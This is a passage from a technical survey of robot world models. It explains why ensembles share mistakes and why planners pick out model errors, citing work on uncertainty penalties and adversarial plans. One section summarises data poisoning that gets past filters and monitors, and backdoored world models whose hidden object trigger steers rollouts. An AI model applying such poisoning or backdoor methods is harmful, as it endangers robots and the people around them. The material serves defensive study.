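Sensors can record false information. A laser scanner measures distance by timing reflected light, and most of that light passes through clean glass. Suppose a glass partition stands two metres ahead of the robot, with a brick wall three metres behind it. The scanner may record five metres of free space, and all five models will then predict that the robot can safely drive four. If the engineers also used the scanner to record outcomes, each model learned to predict $y + m$, where $m$ is the scanner's error, and $m$ became part of the shared error $c$. Testing the models on new recordings from the same scanner wouldn't reveal the error, because the predictions would match the readings. The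 engineers would need an instrument that detects glass, such as an ultrasonic sensor or a bumper.

A third kind of omission is a factor that never varied. A robot that brakes with locked wheels at speed $v$ slides for a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the floor and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. If $\mu$ was 0.6 in every recording, the data fit a simpler rule, $d = 0.085\,v^2$. At 1.5 metres per second this rule predicts a slide of 19 centimetres. On oil with a $\mu$ of 0.05, the robot would slide for 2.3 metres. A model gains nothing in training by treating 0.085 as a number that could change, and further recordings on the same floor only make the models agree on it more closely.

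*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports a real case of this in Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The original code applied its friction setting to the wrong part of the simulation, so the contact between pusher and block was frictionless throughout the training data. A world model could fit those data perfectly without representing friction.

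### Shared components and similar solutions

Khan and Šiljak's ensemble consisted of three predictors that shared one frozen image encoder, meaning that training changed the predictors but not the encoder. This design is popular because it saves computation, but any information the encoder drops is missing for every predictor. To measure this loss, Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier to tell clips with changed friction from unchanged ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 from the raw pixels but only 0.60 from the encoder's output. The encoder had therefore largely removed the evidence of the change before any of the predictors could use it.

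Another way to save computation is to train one network whose last few layers split into several branches, and to treat the branches as the ensemble. The branches share the earlier layers, so a mistake there affects all of them. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) notes that sharing more parameters reduces computation but also makes the members' predictions less diverse. Some recent systems go further and use one network both to predict a future and to evaluate whether it is safe. Wang and colleagues warn that the prediction and the evaluation can then fail together, because they depend on the same representation and data.

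Models that share no parameters may still arrive at similar solutions. Networks that use ReLU, a common activation function, compute functions made of straight pieces, so their predictions follow a straight line far enough beyond the data. Suppose the recordings cover speeds up to 1 metre per second, and the stopping distance at that speed on a dry floor is 8.5 centimetres. A model that continues the curve at its final slope predicts 25.5 centimetres at 2 metres per second, but the true distance is 34 centimetres. Different starting weights change the slope slightly, but all the models tend to predict too short a distance.

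A network may also be too small for its task. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 examples of the curve

$$y = x + \sin(4x) + \sin(13x)$$

with $x$ between −1 and 2. An ensemble of the largest networks learned the curve, and its members disagreed outside the training range, as they should. The smaller networks could not follow all the wiggles, and their disagreement failed to show where they were wrong, even in the middle of the training data. Two more elaborate kinds of ensemble had the same problem. The networks had plenty of data everywhere, so they settled on similar compromises. A network trained to output its own variance did flag the errors, because the training examples exposed the misfit.

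Regularisation can have a similar effect. One common technique limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), this makes each member of an ensemble harder to fool but also makes the members more alike, so an input that fools one is more likely to fool the others. Improving each model separately can therefore make the ensemble a weaker check.

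### Identifiability

Most of these causes involve a quantity that affects the outcome but not the predictions. A quantity is *identifiable* from a model's inputs if different values of it would produce different inputs. Grip isn't identifiable from one photograph of a clean-looking floor, since the photograph would be the same whether the grip was high or low. A short history of the robot's motion makes grip identifiable, because wheels that turn faster than the robot travels must be slipping.

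Khan and Šiljak sort the changes in their tests by whether they are identifiable from the model's inputs. An unusual action is identifiable because the action is one of those inputs. Changed friction is identifiable only from movement across several frames. A shove that no sensor observed isn't identifiable.

A model can also fail to use information that its inputs contain. In the Push-T data, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. The trained predictors barely used the block's earlier motion, even on a slippery floor where it mattered.

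A line of algebra shows what follows for an ensemble. Let $h(x)$ be everything in the input $x$ that affects the members' predictions, so that model $j$ predicts

$$f_j(x) = g_j(h(x))$$

for some function $g_j$. If oil and a dry floor give the same $h(x)$, each model makes the same prediction for both. The spread of the predictions must then be the same too. On the dry floor it is small, because the recordings cover that floor well, so it is equally small on the oil. This holds for any number of members and any starting weights, as long as no member uses the missing information.

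Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not repair their predictors, because they have "nothing to disagree about". This reasoning holds for members that don't use the block's motion. An experiment is needed to show whether a different encoder or a different kind of ensemble would lead some members to use it, and they list that experiment as a next step. Their classifier scores suggest that another encoder could at least preserve more evidence of friction.

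### Poisoned data and adversarial inputs

An attacker can also cause shared errors deliberately by *poisoning* the training data, which means altering some records so that the model learns a chosen mistake. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) changed the recorded outcomes in a limited fraction of the data that developers would use to adapt a world model to a new site. The poisoned models made predictions close to those of accurate models, but planning with the poisoned models worked much worse, and the filters and monitors in the tests did not prevent this. Small prediction errors were enough because the attack placed them where they would change the planner's choice.

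Resampling offers little protection here. Each resample contains altered records in about the same proportion as the full set, so every member learns from them. According to the survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a poisoned model might then predict that a collision will not happen, or leave an obstacle out of its rollouts. If all the members do this, the plan meets the three conditions for a planning hallucination.

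The tampering can also happen before the engineers receive the model. *TrojanWorld* (2026) demonstrates this on three systems. An attacker builds a hidden fault into a world model and distributes the model through a public platform. When a particular physical object comes into view, the fault steers the model's rollouts towards the attacker's chosen action. If engineers downloaded such a model and fine-tuned five copies, all five could easily inherit the fault. Parmar also lists pre-trained encoders as a point of entry, and a frozen encoder would carry the fault unchanged into every member of the ensemble.

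*Adversarial inputs* contain small, deliberate changes that make a network's output wrong. An attacker often needs access to only one network, because inputs made for it tend to fool others that have learned a similar function. *DVERGE* (2020) measured this *transfer* between members of ensembles of image classifiers. With one training method meant to make members diverse, 60% to 70% of the adversarial inputs made for one member also fooled another. With a second method, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members. The paper's own method, which trains directly against shared weaknesses, reduced the transfer.

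Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure the same thing for a whole group. They estimate the smallest number of distinct adversarial inputs that together fool a given share of the models, and divide it by the size of the group. A low value means that the models have the same weaknesses. They compared three groups of networks that recognise handwritten digits:

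- In the first group, the networks differed only in their starting weights.
- The second group also varied the training data, the optimisation and the regularisation, but kept one architecture.
- The third group varied the architecture as well.

The third group needed substantially more distinct attacks than either of the others. Some of that advantage may come from more robust individual models rather than from diversity. The third group was also the most accurate, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% and 98.3%, and the measure gives the highest possible score to a group that the attacks cannot break.

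A second experiment avoids this problem by following a single group over time. The researchers took 20 networks from the most varied group and trained them further on digits labelled by one *teacher* network. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the group fell substantially, though the networks individually remained about as hard to fool as before. The common teacher gave the networks shared weaknesses even though their architectures still differed.

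World models are also fragile to adversarial inputs. *BadWorld* (2026) showed that image changes too small for people to notice can badly damage the rollouts of current interactive world models. Much of the damage was obvious, such as scenes losing their structure. A planner is more likely to act on a false future that looks ordinary, so these results are stronger evidence of fragility than of planning hallucination.

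### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before ensembles of world models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The programs run side by side and a vote decides the output. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by agreement, accepting an answer if two programs gave it, without working out the right answer themselves. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs, and a backup procedure took over when their outputs differed. These methods all depend on separately written programs failing independently.

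*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

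Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times in a million. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them, although the California program failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall.

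The students had not copied from one another, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes gave different answers at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half the faults appeared in at least two programs.

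Knight and Leveson offered two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and testing may catch the unusual faults but miss the common ones. If the second explanation is right, discarding ensemble members that differ from the rest could also leave the common faults in place.

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment was limited to a single task, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some of its advocates disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argued more broadly that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems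 need.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that encloses them. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different coding agents, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

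Voting still helped. The programs averaged 387 failures each, and groups of three that voted averaged 131. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for much of the difference. The other 47 averaged about 173. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, with a maximum of 419. Voting therefore removed almost all the failures unique to the bad program, but two programs with the shared bug could outvote a correct one.

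### How far diversity helps

Diversity is useful in an ensemble of world models when it keeps the models from all making the same error, because their disagreement can then reveal the error. Suppose the engineers replace one of the five dry-floor models in the pillar example with a model that has learned about oil. The predicted clearances become 0.78, 0.80, 0.79, 0.82 and −0.20 metres, and their standard deviation rises from 0.016 to about 0.45 metres. A majority vote would still send the robot into the pillar, but a monitor that checks the standard deviation would stop it.

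Resampling rarely produces such a model. In the artificial test by Jiménez and colleagues, it did not increase the ensemble's variance. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) found that resampling can help when some regions of the input are much noisier than others. When the noise was uniform, resampling gave no significant further benefit to an ensemble with well-tuned *randomised prior functions*. The paper found that these functions could significantly improve an ensemble's predictions.

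With randomised priors, each ensemble member is the sum of a trained network and a network with fixed random weights. Training makes the sum match the recordings. On inputs that look unfamiliar, nothing forces the trained network to cancel the random one, so the members disagree more. If the oil gives the same latent state as a dry floor, each random network gives the same output for both, so the members disagree no more about the oil than about the dry floor. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, ensembles with randomised priors were among those that missed the errors of undersized networks.

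Engineers can also reward ensemble members for disagreeing during training. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) explains that this is difficult because a method that made members disagree only where they were wrong would already be a perfect error detector. In practice, the reward changes correct predictions too, and for large, accurate networks it does more harm than good. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* tries to avoid this by rewarding disagreement on random artificial inputs, which leaves predictions on the training data intact. But this may not make members disagree about a thin film of oil on a familiar floor, which looks much more like the training data than like random noise.

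Ensemble members tend to share fewer mistakes when their training differs more. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) studied 82 image classifiers and counted how often exactly one of two models was right. This happened least often when the models differed only in their starting weights. It happened more often with different training settings, more often still with different architectures and training objectives, and most often with separately collected data. One model trained on the standard ImageNet collection was right 76.5% of the time, and another trained on different data was right 75.5% of the time. Together they were right 83.4% of the time. A model trained on different data was better at recognising man-made objects, and the ImageNet model was better at natural ones. The most different pairs usually had different objectives as well as different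 data, so data may not explain the whole effect.

The table applies these results to the causes described above. The entries for world models are mostly inferences, because the measurements of architecture and data come from classifiers.

| Remedy | Shared errors it can expose | Shared errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Errors about situations that only a few recordings show | Errors about situations that no recording shows; false sensor readings; most poisoning |
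| Randomised prior functions | Errors on inputs that look unfamiliar | Errors about quantities the members don't use; errors of undersized networks |
| Different architectures | Errors from common preferences; some adversarial inputs | Gaps and false readings in data that all members use |
| Different encoders | Errors from information that one encoder drops | Errors about anything the image doesn't show or the predictor doesn't use |
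| Independently collected recordings | Gaps, constant factors and poisoning that affect only one set | Gaps and constant factors common to both sets |
| A different kind of sensor | False readings; quantities that the first sensor can't measure | Faults that both kinds of sensor have |

Independent recordings help only if they vary the factor that causes the mistake. The engineers could deliberately vary the floor and give the model a short history from which to infer the grip. Khan and Šiljak point to rapid motor adaptation, which estimates friction, load and terrain on a real legged robot from about half a second of recent motion. They expect that training across different frictions would very likely fix the problem they found. It would not help with a factor nobody thought to vary, such as a worn wheel or a heavier load.

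## Why does planning pick out the model's mistakes?

A world model that is wrong about only a few paths can still often lead to bad plans, because the planner compares predictions for hundreds or thousands of paths and keeps the best-looking one. A path can look good because it is good or because the model overestimates it, so overestimated paths are much more common among the paths the planner chooses than among those it considers. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

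### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) worked out the statistics for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three projects are all worth zero. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each project's value, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who always picks the project with the highest estimate will be disappointed by that amount on average.

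The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, because that option tends to be chosen for its true value. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of one standard deviation, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly with separation than they first reported.

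The disappointment grows with the number of options. When the options are equally good, it averages 2.0 standard deviations for 30 of them, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Auctions show a related effect, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, in which the winning bid averaged \$10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money. According to the paper, an auction among bidders with different biases selects for bias as well as random error.

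A planner with an ensemble faces the same problem. Suppose it compares 100 plans that all have the same true clearance. The shared error now differs from plan to plan, with a standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of 0.3 metres, and each model adds a private error with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.4 metres. All the errors are normally distributed and independent across plans. The planner averages $M$ models and picks the plan with the largest predicted clearance, which it overestimates by

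$$2.51 \times \sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \frac{s^2}{M}}$$

on average, where 2.51 is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The overestimate divides between shared and private error in proportion to their variances.

| Number of models | Average overestimate of the chosen plan | Part due to shared error | Part due to private error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 m | 0.45 m | 0.80 m |
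| 5 | 0.88 m | 0.65 m | 0.23 m |
| Unlimited | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | 0 |

Adding models is worth doing because it reduces the total error, but the part the models share rises from 0.45 to 0.75 metres. As their private errors average out, the ranking depends more on the shared ones, so the planner selects for those more strongly.

Disagreement between the models gives little sign of this overestimate. When the private errors are normally distributed, an ensemble's average and its spread are independent, so picking the plan with the highest average leaves the typical spread unchanged. With five models, an engineer would compute a standard error of about $0.4/\sqrt{5} = 0.18$ metres for the average, but the overestimate for the chosen plan is almost five times as large.

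In practice, the overestimate may be smaller, because real candidates differ in quality and similar paths have similar errors. But the cross-entropy method searches near its highest-scoring candidates, so if their scores are too high, its next round explores the same mistake.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". If true clearances in the workshop average $m$ with a variance of $\tau^2$, and predictions have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the adjusted prediction is

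$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{prediction} - m)$$

The larger the error variance, the closer the adjusted prediction is to the average. Suppose a model predicts a clearance of 2.0 metres, and true clearances average 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If an engineer estimates $\sigma^2$ only from the disagreement among five models, it is 0.032 and the adjusted prediction is 1.83 metres. Including the error the models share raises $\sigma^2$ to 0.122 and lowers the adjusted prediction to 1.51 metres. The correction is sound, but it needs an estimate of the shared error, which has to come from comparing predictions with real outcomes.

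Fitting several models separately and comparing their answers doesn't remove the winner's curse either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves this with an example in which separately fitted models give nearly the same estimates. The true gain is zero for every possible decision rule, but the predicted gain from the chosen rule is at least $b/(3\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.13b$, where $b$ sets the scale of the effects in the example.

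### Penalties on uncertainty

The standard defence is to lower a path's score where the model is uncertain. Two methods from May 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made this popular in *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions in the real environment. Both methods train a policy on experience simulated by the learned model. This training exploits the model's errors much as a planner does, because it keeps the changes that raise the predicted reward.

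Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r(s,a)$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is the estimated uncertainty of the model's prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. They prove that the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

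$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \left\{ \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi) \right\}$$

where $\eta$ is the expected reward in the real environment and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total uncertainty, with later steps counting less, that policy $\pi$ meets in the model. So the agent does at least as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low, minus a small amount.

The proof assumes that $u$ is *admissible*, meaning it is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. Nobody can check this from recordings alone. In practice, Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts for the outcome, and they acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. This standard deviation is a member's own estimate of scatter, not a measure of disagreement between members. The workshop robot's models all learned a small scatter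 on the dry floor, so $u$ would be small on the oil even though the error there is a metre, and the guarantee would not apply.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement and impose a hard limit. For each state and action they compute the largest gap between any two members' predictions,

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \left\| f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \right\|$$

If the gap between the models' predictions exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and which it can never leave. A policy trained this way learns to avoid states where the models disagree. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty, unlike HALT, lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

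The theory behind MOReL is stricter than its implementation. In the theory, a state and action count as known only if the model's accuracy can be guaranteed for them. The oily floor would then be unknown, since nobody has data from it. The implementation instead checks whether the models in the ensemble agree. At the concrete pillar, the five models' predictions range from 0.78 to 0.82 metres, a gap of at most 4 centimetres. With a threshold of 10 centimetres, the method would label the path as known and let the rollout continue into the pillar.

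Both methods worked well by the standards of 2020. The D4RL benchmark scores policies for simulated walking and running robots from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). MOPO beat MBPO, the method it builds on, in 11 of 12 settings, averaging about 37 to MBPO's 24. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, but the recordings only showed it running straight ahead. MOPO achieved a reward of 2,531, more than the best recording (2,312), while MBPO, which has no penalty, achieved 14.

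MOReL averaged 64 on D4RL. In a separate set of 20 tests, it had the best result in 12 and the next best method in five. Kidambi and colleagues also trained a policy without the HALT state. The policy did fairly well at first, but on several of the robots its real performance dropped sharply after a few hundred rounds of training. They attribute the drop to the policy over-exploiting the model. With HALT, performance rose steadily, and the predicted reward never exceeded the real reward by much.

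These experiments are good evidence that penalties reduce exploitation of the model's errors in regions the recordings barely cover. But they ran each policy in the same simulated world that produced the recordings, so they did not test a robot on a floor whose grip had changed.

Researchers still use both ideas. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty and MOReL's early termination in one framework. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in regions it classes as uncertain, but gives zero reward afterwards instead of a large penalty.

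The main complaint about MOPO is that it can perform poorly even when the recordings contain expert behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes this as a frequent problem in practice. In the original results, for example, MOPO scored 24 on a data set that included expert recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, while MBPO scored 56 and a policy that copied the recordings scored 112.

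### The errors that survive a penalty

A penalty on disagreement changes which mistakes the planner selects. If a planner ranks plans by predicted clearance minus $\lambda$ times disagreement, the score of plan $i$ is

$$y_i + c_i + \bar u_i - \lambda d_i$$

where $y_i$ is the true clearance, $c_i$ the shared error, $\bar u_i$ the average private error and $d_i$ the disagreement. A plan with large private errors usually has a large $d_i$ and drops in the ranking. A plan with a large shared error keeps all of its false advantage. The search therefore favours plans that look good and on which the models agree, and the errors that remain among those plans are mostly shared.

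The penalty can even make a bad plan score better relative to a safe one. Suppose the robot can either pass the oily pillar or take a detour through a corner where it has rarely driven. For the pillar path, the models predict a clearance of 0.80 metres, with a disagreement of 0.016. For the detour, they correctly predict 0.60 metres, but with a disagreement of 0.10. Without a penalty, the pillar path scores 0.20 higher. With $\lambda = 2$, the scores are 0.77 and 0.40, so the difference grows to 0.37, and the robot would still hit the pillar. In at least one navigation experiment, a disagreement penalty did increase collisions.

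Selection also makes a high detection rate less useful than it sounds. For example, a model might score 1,000 candidate paths, correctly rating 990 as acceptable or worse and wrongly rating ten unsafe ones as excellent. A disagreement alarm catches 80% of these errors, so the planner discards eight of the ten paths, and the share of bad candidates falls from 1% to 0.2%. But the two that remain still have the highest scores, so the planner chooses an unsafe path.

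The planner is safe here only if the alarm catches all ten. If the alarm caught each one independently with probability 0.8, it would catch them all with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Paths that cross the same patch of oil are not independent, so the alarm would more likely catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Either way, engineers who measure an alarm's detection rate on randomly chosen predictions will overestimate how well it protects a planner. They need to measure it on the plans the planner selects.

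### Hallucinated value

Selection can also cause errors while an agent is learning. Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, first proposed the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, which Aminmansour and colleagues developed in the retitled journal version of 2024. It concerns Dyna agents, which adjust the value of an action towards the target

$$\hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\hat s', a')$$

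where $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$ are the reward and next state that the model predicts, $\gamma$ is a discount for later rewards, and $Q$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of an action. The maximum picks the action with the highest estimated value in the imagined state, even if the agent can never reach that state.

The test environment Borderworld is a grid with a goal in the middle and a border of cells that the agent can't enter. In most places, the action "west" moves the agent one cell to the left. A neural network that learns this rule is likely to apply it beside the border too, and to predict that the agent will step into the border. If unvisited cells start with a high value, that value spreads to the real cells nearby, and the agent heads for the border instead of the goal. Because the agent can never enter the border, it never gets the experience that would correct the false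 value.

Aminmansour and colleagues ran five versions of Dyna on a 42-by-42 grid for 250,000 steps each. The three that updated the values of real states towards those of imagined states improved slightly and then stopped improving, with falsely high values all along the border. The two that worked backwards from real states earned far more reward.

The researchers built both the model's flaw and the high starting values into this experiment, so it shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common. Their tests of learned models on three standard tasks are more informative. On two of the tasks, all three vulnerable versions did worse than an agent that used no model. On Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole, most versions benefited from the model. Continuing to train the model while the agent acted helped some versions, but the vulnerable ones still generally did no better than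 the agent without a model.

Better training data may help a checking network catch impossible states. Zhao and colleagues train an evaluator to estimate how many steps an agent would need to reach a proposed goal, and to reject goals the agent can't reach. An evaluator trained only on goals the agent had reached could be wrong about impossible ones, so they also train it on goals that the generator proposes. This addresses selection directly, because the training data includes the kind of error the evaluator has to catch. The evaluator still wouldn't identify the oil patch as a hazard without training data that includes oil, because the far end of the aisle is a place the robot normally reaches.

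### Plans as adversarial examples

A planner's search resembles an attacker's search for an adversarial input. The planner keeps changing a sequence of actions until a world model predicts success, so it may produce an adversarial example by accident. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often this happens, calling a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when executed.

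Most benchmarks let the planner observe and replan, which can hide a bad search. Tian and colleagues instead ran a single search using the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate sequences in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they executed the current best plan in a simulator. One task, Wall, required moving through a door between two rooms. Its world model was DINO-WM, as publicly released by its developers.

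Success on Wall peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. The planner solved 122 problems at some point, but its final plans failed on 64 of them, or 52%. Tian and colleagues call this share the *adversarial rate*. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. The rate was between 14% and 68% in seven of them and at most 8% in the other six.

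They also measured the selection effect on Wall. After 10 rounds, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds only 44% did, so on average more than half of one candidate's predicted advantage over another was model error.

The model's own predictions barely helped to identify bad plans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 at separating failed plans from successful ones on Wall. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47, because the search had found plans whose predicted final states resembled real ones. Restricting actions to the range in the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on Cube, a robot arm task, where most bad plans combined ordinary actions in a way the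 model mispredicted.

#### The round-trip check

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose comparing a plan's actions with its predicted states. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the action that leads from one to the other. If the plan is to move ten steps right but the network estimates a move of four, the plan and its prediction are inconsistent.

The world models in the tests predict one state for every block of five actions. Three steps followed by one can end in the same place as two followed by two, so the states can't reveal the individual actions. They can often reveal the sum, which is what the network $g$ estimates. The mismatch of a plan with $H$ blocks is

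$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \right\|^2$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the predicted latent state before block $t$ and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the block's actions. The planner then minimises the predicted cost plus a multiple of $r$. The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to penalise bad plans more than good ones, by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference.

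| World model, task and planner | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, cross-entropy method | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Cube, cross-entropy method | 64% | 79% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, cross-entropy method | 77% | 81% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI (another sampling planner) | 56% | 94% |

These results are for a single search without replanning. On Wall, the check cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time on Wall and Cube and did not require retraining the world model. With replanning, success on Cube rose from 70% to 81%, but on Wall it barely changed (88% and 89%). The standard Wall procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and then gives the robot a second attempt, which a robot would not get after falling down the stairs.

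Tian and colleagues compared the check with a penalty on disagreement among five predictors, which raised success on Wall from 39% to 61%. They traced the failures on Wall to faulty training data, in which the recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. Correcting the labels and fine-tuning the model raised success to 82%. The five predictors presumably learned from the same faulty labels, which would explain why the penalty improved success only about half as much. Penalizing disagreement can therefore still help when the predictors share a fault in their training data.

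The check can lower the success rate when the planner is already sound. On PointMaze, a maze task with an adversarial rate of zero, success fell from 100% to 92%, and with JEPA-WM on the block-pushing task Push-T, it fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and using the check only where the rate is high.

Some planning failures are not caused by the model's errors. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, note that planners often score the state at the end of a long rollout but execute only the first part before replanning. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead was enough to repair performance on Push-T and TwoRoom. On a harder version of TwoRoom, the best planner that relied on a single score reached 26.5%, while planners that aimed for intermediate waypoints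 reached between 78.8% and 92.7%. When a plan fails, an engineer should rule out problems with how the planner scores plans before attributing the failure to the world model.

The round-trip check would probably not stop the workshop robot. Its plan is to turn left, and its model predicts the states that a left turn produces on a dry floor. A network trained on the same recordings would infer a left turn from those states, so the mismatch would be close to zero. The check detects plans whose actions don't match the predicted states. Here they match, even though the prediction is wrong because the floor has an oil patch.

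## Does disagreement keep up with error over a long rollout?

Over a long rollout, disagreement can stay small while the error grows. Disagreement measures how much the models' next-step predictions differ when they start from the same imagined state. By the fiftieth step, most of the error may come from that state being wrong, and the models can easily make similar predictions from it.

### How small errors compound

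Write $s_k$ for the robot's true state after $k$ steps and $\hat s_k$ for the imagined one. Let $f$ be the real dynamics and $\hat f$ the world model, leaving out the actions for brevity. One step later, the error is

$$\hat s_{k+1}-s_{k+1} = \underbrace{\hat f(\hat s_k)-f(\hat s_k)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{f(\hat s_k)-f(s_k)}_{\text{inherited error}}$$

The new error is the mistake the model makes in its latest step. The inherited error arises because that step started from the wrong place. Suppose the new error is never larger than $\epsilon$, and one step of the real dynamics can stretch the gap between two states by a factor of at most $L$. After $H$ steps the total error is then at most

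$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this form and credits it to Asadi and colleagues (2018). If each step adds 1 centimetre of new error, the bound after 50 steps is 50 centimetres for $L = 1$, 11.6 metres for $L = 1.1$, and just under 10 centimetres for $L = 0.9$. An engineer therefore can't infer much about the error after 50 steps from the one-step error alone.

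Disagreement can at best estimate the part of each step's new error that the models don't share. Suppose the oil pushes the workshop robot half a metre off course early in a plan, but the models predict that it stays in the middle of the aisle. They learned from many recordings of the middle of the aisle, so they agree about every later step, and their disagreement doesn't reflect the half-metre error carried over from earlier.

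How fast errors grow also depends on how engineers train the model. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained many versions of the Robotic World Model, a network that predicts the motion of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Some learned to predict only one step ahead from true states, and others learned from their own eight-step rollouts. When Singh started two copies of a one-step model from almost identical internal states, the gap between them grew at 0.61 per second, or about 3.4-fold over two seconds. In the eight-step models, the gap shrank to about 42% of its initial size over the same time.

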